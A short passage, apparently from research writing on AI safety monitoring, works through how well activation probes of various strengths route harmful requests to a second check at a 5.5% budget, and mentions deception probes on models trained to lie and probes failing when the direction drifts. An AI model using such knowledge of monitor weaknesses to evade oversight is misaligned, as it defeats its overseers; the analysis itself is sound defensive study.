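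Suppose a developer can run the second check on only 5.5% of traffic. Random selection would send it 5.5% of the harmful requests. A probe with a d-prime of 2 would send it about 66%, and one with a d-prime of 1 about 27%. The weaker probe has an AUROC of 0.76, about the level that deception probes reached on lies that models had been trained to tell. It would be a poor basis for blocking anyone, but it would send the second check about five times as many harmful requests as random selection would. If the direction has turned so far that the probe's AUROC is below 0.5, the probe would send fewer than random selection.
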